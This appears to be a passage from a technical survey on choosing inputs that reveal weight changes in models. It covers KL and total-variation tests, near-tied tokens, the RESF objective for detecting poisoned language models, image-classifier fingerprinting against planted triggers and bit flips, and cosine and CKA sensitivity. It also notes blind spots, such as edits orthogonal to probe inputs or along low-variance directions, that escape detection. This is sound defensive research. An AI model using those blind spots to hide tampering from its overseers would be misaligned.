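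These values determine how many queries are needed to detect the change. Chauvin and colleagues derive the error rates of the best possible test for a small change, given $n$ independent answers to the same prompt. Their result implies that keeping false alarms and missed changes at 5% each requires an $n$ of about $10.8 / (\Delta^\top F \Delta)$, which is roughly 1,100 queries for the tied prompt and 41,000 for the prompt with a gap of 5.

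Total variation can rank inputs differently from KL divergence even when the change is small, because total variation grows with $\delta_i$ and KL divergence grows with $\delta_i^2/p_i$. Suppose a token's probability moves from 50% to 53% on one input and from 1% to 2% on another. Total variation is 0.03 for the first input and 0.01 for the second. KL divergence is 0.0018 for the first and 0.0031 for the second, because doubling the probability of a rare token is easier to detect over many queries than slightly raising that of a common one.

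### Large changes, rare tokens and small samples

Lowering the temperature to 0.1 multiplies the effect of every logit shift by ten, so the same shift of 0.2 now takes the tied prompt from 50% to 88%. The table gives exact values for that prompt at both temperatures.

| Measure | Upper limit | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, original to changed | none | 0.0050 | 0.43 |
| KL, changed to original | none | 0.0050 | 0.33 |
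| Jensen–Shannon | 0.69 | 0.0012 | 0.090 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 | 0.0012 | 0.092 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.050 | 0.38 |

At $T = 0.1$ the quadratic formula predicts 0.5 for both KL divergences, which is too high by 15% in one direction and by about 50% in the other.

KL divergence and total variation can disagree more when the change affects a rare token. Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 1% and the changed model gives it $10^{-30}$, with the lost 1% going to the only other token. The KL divergence from original to changed is 0.63, higher than for the tied prompt at $T = 0.1$. Total variation is only 0.01, so the best guesser identifies the model from a single answer 50.5% of the time, against 69% for the tied prompt. A tester would need about 300 queries without seeing the token to reject the original model at the 5% level.

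KL has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the changed model gives zero probability to a token that the original can produce. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, but many services sample only from the $k$ most probable tokens, which sets the probability of all the others to zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence or total variation is therefore safer for someone who has both models and is searching for large disagreements.

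Hu and colleagues justify KL by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that the best test for a given false-alarm rate uses the ratio of the data's likelihoods under the two models. KL is the average logarithm of that ratio, and they conclude that the input with the largest KL gives the lowest rate of missed changes. This holds in the limit of many queries. With one or a few queries, the average can come almost entirely from a token that the tester is unlikely to see, as in the example of the 1% token.

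The direction of KL also matters to a tester who knows the original model well. The reverse divergence is large when the changed model often produces a token that the original almost never did, and seeing one such token is strong evidence of a change. The forward divergence is large when the changed model has stopped producing a token that the original did produce, and the tester needs many queries to notice this if the token was rare.

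Black-box testers face a further problem because they see tokens, not probabilities. They can estimate the probabilities from token frequencies, but if two tokens are equally likely answers to a prompt and the model hasn't changed, three samples will all be the same token a quarter of the time. The estimated KL divergence from the reference is then infinite. Total variation stays finite, and Chauvin and colleagues use it, averaged over several prompts, as their test statistic.

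The estimate is biased upwards, however. If the reference is exactly 50/50, three new answers from the same model give an average total variation of 0.25, though the true value is zero. A model that always outputs the same one of the two tokens gives 0.5 every time. The tester therefore has to compare the estimate with what an unchanged model would give at the same sample size, not with zero.

### The phase transition at low temperature

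The two-token formula contains two effects that compete as the temperature falls. Dividing by $T^2$ amplifies the shift, but the probability of the second token shrinks, which reduces $p(1-p)$. Chauvin and colleagues work out which effect wins for any number of tokens. Let $k$ be the number of tokens that share the highest logit. For a weight change of fixed direction and very small size,

$$\frac{\Delta^\top F\,\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } k = 1 \\ \infty & \text{if } k \ge 2 \end{cases} \qquad \text{as } T \to 0$$

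They call this a phase transition. When one token leads by $m$, the combined probability of the others falls roughly as $\exp(-m/T)$, which shrinks faster than $1/T^2$ grows. When two or more tokens tie, each keeps an equal share of the probability however low the temperature $T$ goes. The variance of their logit shifts then approaches a fixed number, so its product with $1/T^2$ grows without limit.

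A weight change that shifts all the tied logits equally is an exception to the divergence, because it leaves the tie in place. Chauvin and colleagues show that a change in a random direction avoids this exception with probability one. Edits are not random, though, and an input whose layer vectors are orthogonal to a rank-one edit will not reveal the edit at any temperature.

Exact ties and near-ties behave differently as $T$ approaches 0. For a gap of 1, the factor $p(1-p)/T^2$ is 0.20 at $T = 1$, rises to a peak of 0.44 near $T = 0.42$ and falls to 0.005 at $T = 0.1$. In general, the best temperature is about 0.42 times the gap, and lowering it further makes an infinitesimal weight change harder to detect.

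Near-ties can still detect real weight changes, because real changes are not infinitesimal. In the toy model, the prompt about the city most worth a visit gave "Paris" a lead of 0.1 over "Lyon". The theorem assigns this prompt a detectability of zero at temperature zero, but a weight change that cut the lead by 0.2 switched the answer. At temperature zero, one query with a near-tied prompt detects a weight change if and only if the change reverses the gap, so a searcher who can't find exact ties should look for the smallest gaps.

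Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties, even though two real numbers are almost never equal. They gave nine open models 20,000 short prompts each, ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, and kept the prompts that produced more than one answer. Each model yielded between 105 and 1,182 such prompts, or 0.5% to 6%.

They suggest rounding as one cause. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. Two logits in that range can therefore round to the same value even if they differ by 0.1.

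Outputs can also vary because servers do not repeat their arithmetic exactly. The number of requests that a server processes together can change the order of additions, and hence the last digits of the logits. This probably matters more than ties at a temperature of exactly zero, where standard software picks one top token by a fixed rule, so a tie alone would not make the answer vary. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that many commercial services behave differently at zero than the limit of very low temperatures would predict. Some of their "ties" are therefore likely to be near-ties in which small numerical errors determine the top token.

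### An objective that avoids ties

Hu and colleagues start from the same quadratic formula and arrive at almost the opposite advice. They do not know the weight change, so they look for inputs with a large *trace* of $F$, the sum of its diagonal entries. Averaged over random directions, the KL divergence is proportional to this trace. Computing it takes a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, so they look for a cheaper substitute in the *entropy* of the output:

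$$H(x) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. It is zero when one token is certain and $\log 2$, or 0.69, when two tokens are equally likely. Its gradient takes a single backward pass through the network, and Hu and colleagues relate it to the trace by

$$\mathrm{tr}\,F(x) \ge \frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta H(x) \rVert^2}{(\log |V|)^2}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Their proof assumes that $|1 + \log p_i|$ never exceeds $\log|V|$, which is false for very improbable tokens. The inequality survives all the same. The gradients of the probabilities add up to zero, so replacing the 1 by $H$ changes nothing in the entropy gradient, and the quantity that then needs a limit is the variance of $\log p_i$. That variance stays below $(\log|V|)^2$.

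RESF, their method, searches for inputs that maximise

$$J(x) = \lVert \nabla_\theta H(x) \rVert - \lambda H(x)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy penalty. The penalty discourages uncertain outputs, which vary from query to query even when the model has not changed.

A lower bound can be close to zero while the quantity above it is large, and this is what happens at a tie. With two tokens at $T = 1$, entropy depends on the weights only through the gap $m$, and differentiating it gives

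$$\lVert \nabla_\theta H \rVert = m\,p(1-p)\,\lVert \nabla_\theta m \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{tr}\,F = p(1-p)\,\lVert \nabla_\theta m \rVert^2$$

Entropy peaks when the tokens tie, so its slope there is zero. The table leaves out the factors of $\lVert \nabla_\theta m \rVert$, which depend on the network.

| Probability of top token | Fisher trace, $p(1-p)$ | Entropy gradient, $m\,p(1-p)$ | Entropy |
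|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 82% | 0.148 | 0.224 | 0.47 |
| 94% | 0.056 | 0.155 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.06 |

The entropy gradient is largest when the more likely token has a probability near 82%, where the Fisher trace is about 59% of its maximum. The penalty moves the optimum further from a tie between the two tokens. If $\lambda$ is half of $\lVert \nabla_\theta m \rVert$, the best probability is about 94%. If $\lambda$ is at least $\lVert \nabla_\theta m \rVert$, the two-token objective keeps rising as that probability approaches 100%, where the output hardly responds to small weight changes.

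The two prescriptions suit different testers. A tie is useful to someone who can set the temperature near zero and compare repeated answers. At $T = 1$ it loses most of its power, and detecting a shift of 0.2 takes 1,100 queries. Hu and colleagues record their reference at a temperature of 0.7 and expect the provider to choose the temperature later. A sharply peaked output helps there because their test, described in a later section, treats a token outside the expected set as evidence of tampering.

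In their experiments, detection fell when the served model ran at a lower temperature than the recording, although five inputs together still detected more than 84% of poisoned models at $T = 0.1$. The theorem predicts this kind of drop in detection when there is a single leading token.

An ablation by Hu and colleagues supports combining the gradient with the penalty in their own test. On Qwen2.5-0.5B models fully fine-tuned on poisoned data, the detection rate with one input was 64% when they only maximised the entropy gradient, 43% when they only minimised the entropy, and 89% when they did both. The three options ranked the same way for changes to the last three layers and for LoRA, but with lower detection rates. They did not try the Fisher trace itself, so the ablation can't show how much the detection rate drops when using the substitute, which needs less computation.

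### RESF's false-alarm bound

Hu and colleagues also offer a guarantee for low-entropy inputs. Let $p^*$ be the probability of the top token. An unchanged model then produces some other token with probability $1 - p^*$, and a tester who accepted only the top token would raise a false alarm each time. They claim that

$$1 - p^* \le \frac{H}{\log|V|}$$

The claimed limit fails when two tokens are equally likely. The entropy is then 0.693, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the limit is 0.693 / 10.82, or 0.064, but the true rate is 0.5.

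For a given entropy, $1 - p^*$ is smallest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, because spreading it thinly produces a lot of entropy from very little probability. The proof wrongly assumes that $1 - p^*$ is largest in this case. False alarms are most frequent when the remaining probability is concentrated on a few tokens.

A valid bound follows directly from the definition of entropy, which is the average of $-\log p_i$. No token has a smaller $-\log p_i$ than the top one, so the average is at least $-\log p^*$, and therefore

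$$1 - p^* \le 1 - \exp(-H)$$

For the two-token tie, this gives exactly 0.5. To keep false alarms below 5%, the claimed bound would allow an entropy of 0.54, but a two-token output with that entropy produces its less likely token about 23% of the time. The valid bound requires an entropy of at most 0.051.

Because of the error, the formula gives no basis for choosing an entropy limit or $\lambda$. The error does not undermine the detection rates that Hu and colleagues report, because the test they used accepts every token that the original model plausibly produces. With a single input, its false-alarm rate was 0.24% to 1.52% across the five models in their main experiment, and it reached 2.12% when they ran an unchanged model at a temperature of 1.0.

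### Image classifiers that return one label

An image classifier that returns only its top label gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, like a language model at temperature zero, so the entropy penalty is unnecessary. Several methods for classifiers instead seek uncertainty by placing images near a *decision boundary*, where two or more classes tie.

Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, aim for boundaries where many classes meet. Their method, IBSF, adjusts an image to maximise the partial entropy $-\sum p_c \log p_c$ over the $K$ leading classes. With three or more classes, the maximum is at equal probabilities of $1/K$. (With two it would be at 37% each, leaving 26% for the other classes.)

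To argue for IBSF, Bai and colleagues define sensitivity as the expected *cross-entropy* between the original output $p$ and the changed output $q$, $-\sum q_i \log p_i$. They assume that tampering is as likely to raise a probability as to lower it, so the average of $q_i$ is $p_i$ and the expected cross-entropy equals the entropy of the original output. This entropy is $\log k$ when $k$ classes tie, so they conclude that sensitivity rises with $k$.

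The derivation does not support that conclusion. Cross-entropy is not zero when two distributions are equal, and the final expression would have the same value if the weights had not changed, so it measures the uncertainty of the output distribution rather than its response to a weight change. KL divergence would have kept the terms in $\delta_i^2$ that the averaging removes.

There is a better reason to expect sensitivity to increase with the number of classes. Suppose $k$ classes are tied almost exactly, and a weight change shifts their logits by independent random amounts with the same distribution. Each class is then equally likely to end up with the largest logit, so the recorded label stays the same with probability $1/k$. The label changes half the time with two classes, two thirds of the time with three and 90% of the time with ten. Bai and colleagues also found this increase in their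 experiments.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, report that earlier boundary methods detected tampering markedly better than gradient methods. They try to combine the two approaches by looking for images near decision boundaries where the output also has a steep gradient. Their objective takes the $K$ highest logits, minimises their variance and rewards the length of the vector they form. Low variance brings the classes close to a tie, and large logits are meant to make the output respond more strongly to changes in the weights.

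Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, compared five such objectives on the same models. They trained three architectures on each of three image datasets, then made 30 modified versions of each of the nine models, five for each of six kinds of modification. They counted how often the top label changed on 500 images per method and model. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed. SSF is the gradient-norm method of He and colleagues. PublicCheck alters an image through a generative model until its label changes, and MiSentry maximises disagreement with a set of sample modified models while keeping the output's entropy in an ordinary range.

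| Modification | SDBF | IBSF | PublicCheck | MiSentry | SSF | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 21.4 | 15.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Attack on one chosen image | 19.0 | 13.2 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 18.9 | 0.9 |
| Planted trigger | 79.4 | 76.3 | 49.8 | 38.7 | 30.6 | 6.4 |
| Flipping up to five stored bits | 48.0 | 47.2 | 25.7 | 10.0 | 0.03 | 2.3 |
| Quantisation | 66.4 | 61.0 | 51.7 | 43.0 | 18.8 | 21.1 |
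| Pruning | 62.0 | 61.4 | 40.8 | 28.1 | 9.7 | 11.6 |
| Average | 49.4 | 45.8 | 29.4 | 20.8 | 13.0 | 7.1 |

The two methods that seek many-class ties have the highest averages, and SDBF scores higher than IBSF on every modification. Results vary widely across modifications, however. Hoque and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the last layer as soon as one test prediction changed. Those modifications are therefore very slight, and even SDBF images changed label only about a fifth of the time.

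Most surprisingly, SSF's images changed label less often than ordinary images under four of the six modifications, including fine-tuning of the last layer, whose weights SSF's score is meant to track. He et al. had reported much higher detection rates for their own images.

Part of the difference may come from the score. The published formula uses gradients of probabilities, which are large when classes are nearly tied. Hoque and colleagues adapted released code and describe its objective as the gradient of a statistic built from log-probabilities. The gradient of a class's log-probability is largest when that class is improbable and another is nearly certain, so maximising it could lead the search away from ties. Hoque and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their networks and modifications also differed from the original ones, and they wrote their own versions of SDBF and MiSentry,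 so small differences between methods may not hold for the inventors' code.

Two further experiments by Hoque and colleagues suggest that near-ties between the top classes are the main source of sensitivity. When they narrowed the range of entropy that MiSentry allows from the full range of ordinary images to the middle fifth, the rate of changed labels on one model fell from 26.8% to 17.6%. They also built their own method, MAZE, which maximises disagreement with modified models but rejects any image whose top class has an unusually small lead. Its images changed label 7.2% of the time, barely more than ordinary photographs. MAZE also keeps an image's representation close to those of ordinary images, so the rule against small leads may not explain all of the lost sensitivity.

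## Choosing an objective for similarity judgements

A divergence compares two models' outputs on one input, whereas a similarity judgement involves at least two inputs. The search can look for a pair of inputs whose cosine similarity changes as much as possible, or for a triplet in which the weight change flips which of two candidates is judged closer to the third input. The pairs whose cosine similarity changes most are often useless for constructing such triplets.

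### How a cosine responds to a shift

Let $a$ and $b$ be the representations of two inputs, $c$ their cosine, and $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ the same vectors rescaled to length 1. Suppose a weight change shifts $a$ by $\delta$ while $b$ stays put, as in a search tool that keeps its old document store after an update. The new cosine is

$$\frac{(a+\delta)\cdot\hat b}{\lVert a+\delta\rVert}$$

The top line equals $c\lVert a\rVert + \delta\cdot\hat b$, and for a small shift the bottom line is about $\lVert a\rVert + \delta\cdot\hat a$. Dividing and keeping only first-order terms gives

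$$\Delta c \approx \frac{\delta\cdot(\hat b - c\,\hat a)}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

The vector $\hat b - c\,\hat a$ is the part of $\hat b$ at right angles to $a$, and its length is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. In the help-desk example, a weight change raised the third number of question A from 2 to 2.1. The formula predicts that the cosine with B rises by 0.0025 and the cosine with C falls by 0.0109. The exact figures are 0.0022 and 0.0109.

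A shift along $a$ doesn't change the cosine, because it changes only the vector's length. The cosine of a nearly identical pair also barely changes, since $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ is close to zero when $c$ is close to 1. Orthogonal pairs are the most sensitive. For vectors of length 1, a sideways shift of 0.1 can move a cosine of 0 to 0.0995, but it lowers a cosine of 1 by only 0.005.

A given shift also changes the cosine less when the vector is long. If $a$ has length 10 instead of 1, the same shift of 0.1 moves the cosine of an orthogonal pair by only 0.01. Bai and colleagues' argument for long representations doesn't apply to cosines, because doubling the length of the vector entering a linear layer doubles both the layer's output and the shift that a weight change causes in it, so the cosine moves exactly as far as before. Length matters in systems that rank by plain dot products, where the score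 changes by $\delta\cdot b$, so the scores of pairs with a long $b$ change most.

The figure of 0.0995 assumes that the shift points at $b$. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a shift of length 0.1 in a random direction typically has a component of about 0.003 along any chosen vector, so an orthogonal pair's cosine typically moves by about 0.003. The shift also lengthens $a$ by about 0.5%, which shrinks all of $a$'s cosines in the same proportion. This second-order effect is the larger of the two for pairs with a cosine above roughly 0.5, but it cannot change the order of the cosines.

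### Near-tied triplets

Write $\hat b_1$ and $\hat b_2$ for the rescaled representations of the help-desk tool's two candidates, B and C. When only A's representation moves, both cosines have the same denominator, and the tool returns B exactly when

$$(a+\delta)\cdot(\hat b_1 - \hat b_2) > 0$$

This condition holds for shifts of any size. Before the weight change, the left side is about −0.006, so the tool returns C. Raising A's third number by 0.015 brings the left side to zero but moves neither cosine by more than 0.002. A search that ranked pairs by how far their cosines move would miss this triplet.

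The shortest shift that flips the choice has length

$$\frac{|a\cdot(\hat b_1-\hat b_2)|}{\lVert \hat b_1-\hat b_2\rVert}$$

which is 0.0094 here, against a length of 3 for $a$ itself. The bottom line matters because two candidates can be nearly tied simply by being near-duplicates. Suppose C were a light rewording of B, with $\lVert\hat b_1-\hat b_2\rVert = 0.01$, and the two cosines again differed by 0.002. The shortest flipping shift would then have length 0.6, more than 60 times longer. Few users would care about that flip anyway.

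Some systems compare a single pair's cosine $c$ with a fixed threshold, such as a duplicate detector that merges texts with a cosine above 0.95. The margin is then $c - 0.95$, and the useful pairs are those just above or below the threshold. Their cosines change less under a given shift than those of orthogonal pairs. At a cosine of 0.95, shifting a vector of length 1 by 0.1 changes the score by at most about 0.03.

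### Objectives for known and unknown changes

Let $s_\theta(x,y)$ be the cosine of inputs $x$ and $y$ under weights $\theta$. The margin of a triplet is

$$m_\theta(x;y,z) = s_\theta(x,y) - s_\theta(x,z)$$

Someone who has both versions of a model can search for pairs that maximise $|s_{\theta'}(x,y) - s_\theta(x,y)|$. For triplets, the corresponding difference in margins is a poor objective, because a margin that falls from 0.5 to 0.1 counts for more than one that goes from 0.05 to −0.05, and only the second changes the choice. A better objective is

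$$\max_{x,y,z}\ \min\{\,m_\theta(x;y,z),\ -m_{\theta'}(x;y,z)\,\}$$

It scores the first example −0.1 and the second 0.05. A positive value means the original model ranks $y$ closer to $x$ and the changed model ranks $z$ closer, and the value is the smaller of the two leads. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used a minimum of this kind to find images that two classifiers label differently. They replaced the exact minimum with a smooth approximation to make the optimisation more efficient.

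If the weight change is unknown, the search can use the first-order rule instead of a second model and look for pairs that maximise $\lVert\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x,y)\rVert$. Cosine similarity is a single number, so one backward pass gives its whole gradient, whereas the Jacobian of the logits needs one pass per vocabulary token. The gradient has to include the weights' effect on the representations of both $x$ and $y$, unless the representation of $y$ was stored before the change.

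For a triplet, the smallest weight change that flips the choice has, to first order, length

$$\frac{|m_\theta|}{\lVert\nabla_\theta m_\theta\rVert}$$

and the searcher minimises this ratio. If the weight change is Gaussian noise of typical size $\rho$ spread over $d$ weights, the margin moves by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\rho\lVert\nabla_\theta m_\theta\rVert/\sqrt d$. An exact tie then breaks each way half the time, and a margin equal to one standard deviation flips 16% of the time. The same logic makes near-tied tokens useful. The ratio also screens out near-duplicates automatically, because if $y$ and $z$ are almost the same text, their cosines with $x$ move together and $\nabla_\theta m_\theta$ is small. Like the Frobenius norm, it can still miss a change confined to a few directions.

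### Movement within a model and between versions

The distance that one input's representation moves between the two versions, $\lVert r_{\theta'}(x) - r_\theta(x)\rVert$, can be a misleading objective because it can be large even when similarity judgements stay the same. Suppose the weight change rotates every two-number representation by a quarter turn, so that $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0, 1)$. The cosine between each input's old and new representation is then 0, but the cosine between any two inputs is the same in both models, because a rotation preserves angles. A search tool would return the same documents as before if it recomputed its whole store, but irrelevant documents if it kept the old store and rotated only the queries.

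The right objective depends on how the system uses the representations. The distance between versions is relevant when the system compares old representations directly with new ones. Otherwise, the searcher should compute cosines within each version and compare them between versions.

Adding the same vector to every representation can change similarity judgements based on cosines. Take A at $(1, 0)$, B at $(3, 1)$ and C at $(1, 0.5)$. A's cosine is 0.949 with B and 0.894 with C, so B is judged more similar to A. Adding $(0, 2)$ to all three leaves the cosine with B at 0.949 but raises the cosine with C to 0.997, so C is now judged more similar. Changing the offset in a model's last layer shifts every representation in this way, while the distances between them stay the same.

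*Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) proposes a test for copied embedding models, which are models whose output is the representation itself. The test is meant to keep working after someone has applied the same transformations to all the outputs by rotating, rescaling or shifting them.

### Similarity matrices and CKA

Researchers who compare whole models usually look at many inputs at once. For $n$ inputs, a *similarity matrix* is an $n \times n$ table whose entries are the dot products of every pair of representations. Subtracting the average representation from each one first makes it a *centred* similarity matrix. Let $K$ be the centred matrix from the original model and $L$ the one from the changed model. *Linear centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity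 of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought into the study of neural networks, is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}$$

CKA is the cosine between the two matrices when each is written as one long list, and it lies between 0 and 1. *POUR* (2025), a paper on unlearning, proves that rotating all the representations or multiplying them by one constant leaves CKA at 1. Centring also makes it ignore a common offset. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes that general linear maps, which can stretch some directions more than others, change CKA.

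Because of these invariances, CKA does not reliably detect changes in cosine judgements. In the example with the offset of $(0, 2)$, CKA is exactly 1 even though the nearest neighbour changes.

CKA also registers small changes weakly. *AttnDiff* (2026), which uses CKA to recognise models derived from one another, proves that if the change in the centred matrix has a Frobenius norm of $\varepsilon$ times the original's, then

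$$1 - \mathrm{CKA} \le 2\varepsilon^2$$

A 5% change therefore lowers CKA by at most 0.005. This low sensitivity helps in recognising a fine-tuned copy as a relative of the original, but makes the fine-tuning itself harder to detect. A change that affects few inputs is even easier to miss. Suppose a weight change moves the representations of five out of 1,000 typical inputs to the centre of the cloud, erasing their similarities to particular other inputs. The five inputs' rows and columns hold at most about 1% of the matrix's squared norm, so CKA stays at about 0.995 or higher.

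But a single input can also distort the score. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, describe how Davari and colleagues took two identical sets of representations and brought CKA almost to zero by moving one input's representation far enough in one set, without making the classes any harder to separate. CKA falls because the outlier's own entry dominates that set's similarity matrix. For 1,000 inputs spread evenly over 100 dimensions, it approaches about 0.01. Davari and colleagues also tuned a network's layers to reach chosen CKA scores while barely changing its behaviour. A search that minimised CKA between two versions of a model could therefore succeed by finding one input with an extreme representation, even if no similarity judgement had flipped.

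The effect of a change on CKA also depends on its direction. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) altered one principal component of a dataset at a time (a direction along which the data vary independently of the others) and found that the effect on CKA grows with the square of that component's variance, so a component with a tenth of the variance has a hundredth of the effect. An edit along a low-variance direction can therefore reorder near-ties while barely changing CKA.

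Small samples bias similarity scores upward. Random vectors with many more dimensions than there are inputs are nearly orthogonal to one another, so their similarity matrices are close to multiples of the identity matrix, and any two such matrices are nearly the same up to scale. For example, two unrelated sets of 100 random 4,096-dimensional vectors have a CKA of about 0.98. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found this inflation in methods for tracing the origin of language models, which often use few inputs, and largely removed it with a debiased estimator. However, *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out that CKA has no unbiased estimator, and that dividing by the overall scale, which must be estimated from the same sample, increases the number of inputs needed for an accurate value.

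Someone looking for individual sensitive inputs can keep the useful part of CKA, its indifference to rotation, without pooling everything into one number. With a fixed reference set $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the quantity

$$D(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(s_{\theta'}(x,r_j) - s_\theta(x,r_j)\right)^2$$

gives each input its own score, and an outlier elsewhere in the set cannot swamp it. Narrower kernels, which count only close neighbours as similar, are a step in the same direction. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that a narrow-kernel version of CKA depended more on the particular images than the linear version did, and needed 30,000 images to settle instead of 10,000.

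### Constructed inputs that separate models

Three studies come closest to building inputs for this purpose. None of them compares a model with an edited version of itself.

Golan and colleagues tested which image classifiers judge images most like people do. Good classifiers nearly all agree on ordinary test images, so the researchers synthesised images on which two models disagreed. Each search started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until, for example, model A detected a 7 and no 3 while model B detected a 3 and no 7. They kept an image only if the weakest of these four conditions reached a probability of 0.75. For handwritten digits, they used every possible pair of nine models and showed 30 people 720 of the synthesised images and 100 ordinary ones. For small colour photographs, they used seven models, 420 synthesised images in each of two rounds, and 60 people in all. The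 models that best predicted human judgements also learn what images of each class look like, but no model matched people as well as people matched each other.

All of these models came from separate training runs, mostly with different architectures, and the search targeted class labels. The method needs only gradients from the two models, so it could also be used on an original and an edited model. Golan and colleagues warn that a search cannot succeed where both models assign the same regions of image space to the two classes. After a small edit, those regions coincide almost everywhere, so the search would have little space in which to find a disagreement.

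In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) studied similarity within a single model. They searched for texts that the model scores as similar to an unrelated target text, and called these texts collisions. When they allowed nonsensical text, the model classified 97.8% of the collisions as paraphrases on one standard dataset. They also inserted collisions into irrelevant news articles that a search system had ranked between 900th and 1,000th, which moved about half of the articles into the top ten. Keeping the text natural reduced the success rate on most tasks.

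Song and colleagues' transfer tests are more relevant to weight changes. They took collisions built for one fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, and tried them on a second BERT fine-tuned from the same starting weights with a different random seed. They found that 64.5% of the nonsensical collisions still worked, but none worked on a model fine-tuned from RoBERTa, a different pretrained network. The collisions that failed on the second BERT are texts that one model classifies as paraphrases and a closely related model does not. They are in effect sensitive inputs found by accident, since the search didn't use the second model. Adding that model to the objective should find such inputs more often, though Song and colleagues didn't try this.

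Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, come nearest to a triplet objective. They measure how strongly a model's representation of an image reacts to a small distortion $\epsilon$ of its pixels:

$$d(\epsilon) = \lVert J\epsilon\rVert$$

Here $J$ holds derivatives with respect to the pixels, not the weights. For each base image, they look for two distortions, $u$ and $v$, that make $\log\left(d(u)/d(v)\right)$ vary as much as possible from model to model. The image, the image plus $u$ and the image plus $v$ form a triplet. The log ratio is negative when the model places the version with $u$ closer to the original than the version with $v$, and positive when the order is reversed. Two models disagree about the triplet if their values have opposite signs. Rotating a model's representations doesn't affect $d$, and scaling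 them cancels in the ratio.

Feather and colleagues generated these distortions for layers of two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on 100 base images. AlexNet was more sensitive to distortions of textured areas and ResNet50 to distortions of smooth ones, and three newly trained copies of each network showed the same difference. Models trained on images with altered textures still grouped by architecture. When the set included models trained to resist adversarial examples, the distortions instead separated the models by type of training. The method can therefore separate networks that differ only in their weights, although adversarial training changes a network far more than an edit does.

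With two models, the best distortions solve the generalised eigenvalue problem $J_A^\top J_A\,\epsilon = \lambda\,J_B^\top J_B\,\epsilon$. If A is the original model and B is an edited version, every $\lambda$ equals 1 when the two behave identically around the base image. Values far from 1 mark the distortions to which the edit changed the response most. The method takes the base image as given, so for an edit that affects few inputs, a searcher would first have to find a base image near the affected region. Feather and colleagues caution that their sensitivities hold only for infinitesimally small distortions.

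### Embedding models before and after a weight change

Existing comparisons of an embedding model with its own altered version use ordinary queries. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) counts how often quantising a model to 4 bits changes its top answer when the same network is used as a classifier and as a search engine.

| Model | Top label changed | Top search result changed |
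|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (images) | 6.2% | 45.5% |
| ViT-L/16 (images) | 2.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (text) | 4.3% | 33.4% |

The text row compares a fine-tuned classifier with the original embedding model. When the same text model was used in both roles, the rates were 8.6% and 41.2%.

Zhou and colleagues explain the difference by the margin between the top two scores. If no score moves by more than $\varepsilon$, a top result that leads by at least $2\varepsilon$ must keep its place. Training a classifier pushes the correct class away from all the others. Training a retrieval model separates each matching document only from the few non-matching ones it is paired with, so nothing pushes the first result away from the second. The median margin was 5.73 times the $2\varepsilon$ threshold in classification and 0.081 times the threshold in retrieval.

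These experiments also give indirect evidence for choosing inputs by dividing the margin by the expected movement. Across 2,118 combinations of model, task, quantiser and precision, the median lead divided by $2\varepsilon$ had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the share of top answers that changed. The correlation was −0.58 for the lead alone and +0.05 for the size of the score shifts alone. The evidence is indirect because the figures compare whole configurations rather than single queries. Measuring $\varepsilon$ also requires having both versions.

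A lead below $2\varepsilon$ does not guarantee that the result will change. At 4 bits, 94% to 100% of search queries fall below this threshold, but fewer than half of them change their top result. The threshold assumes the worst case, in which the leader loses $\varepsilon$ and a rival gains $\varepsilon$, but in practice much of the movement is common to both and cancels. A searcher with both models should therefore compute the two margins directly. The search should also cover rivals beyond the runner-up. In image retrieval, the old runner-up took first place in only 39.7% of the changes, and in the rest the new top result came from further down the list.

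*Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders* (Han, 2026) found a weaker link at the level of queries. It compared the score gap between the tenth and eleventh documents with how often 3-bit quantisation pushed the tenth out of the top ten. Smaller gaps meant more changes, with a rank correlation of roughly −0.6 to −0.8, but the size of the gap made only a moderate difference outside the 10% of queries with the largest gaps. Han did not divide the gap by how far each query's scores move, which may be why it predicted so little.

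Many of these flips do no harm. In the four models for which Han measured it, 4-bit quantisation with a separate scale for every 16 weights replaced 13% to 22% of the top ten documents, but a standard score of ranking quality barely changed. About 98% of the documents that dropped out were irrelevant to the query. Zhou and colleagues, who used a coarser scale for every 128 weights and looked at the top result, found more damage. When a relevant top result was replaced, the replacement was irrelevant 66% of the time. Someone looking for flips that matter can restrict the triplets to those with one relevant and one irrelevant candidate.

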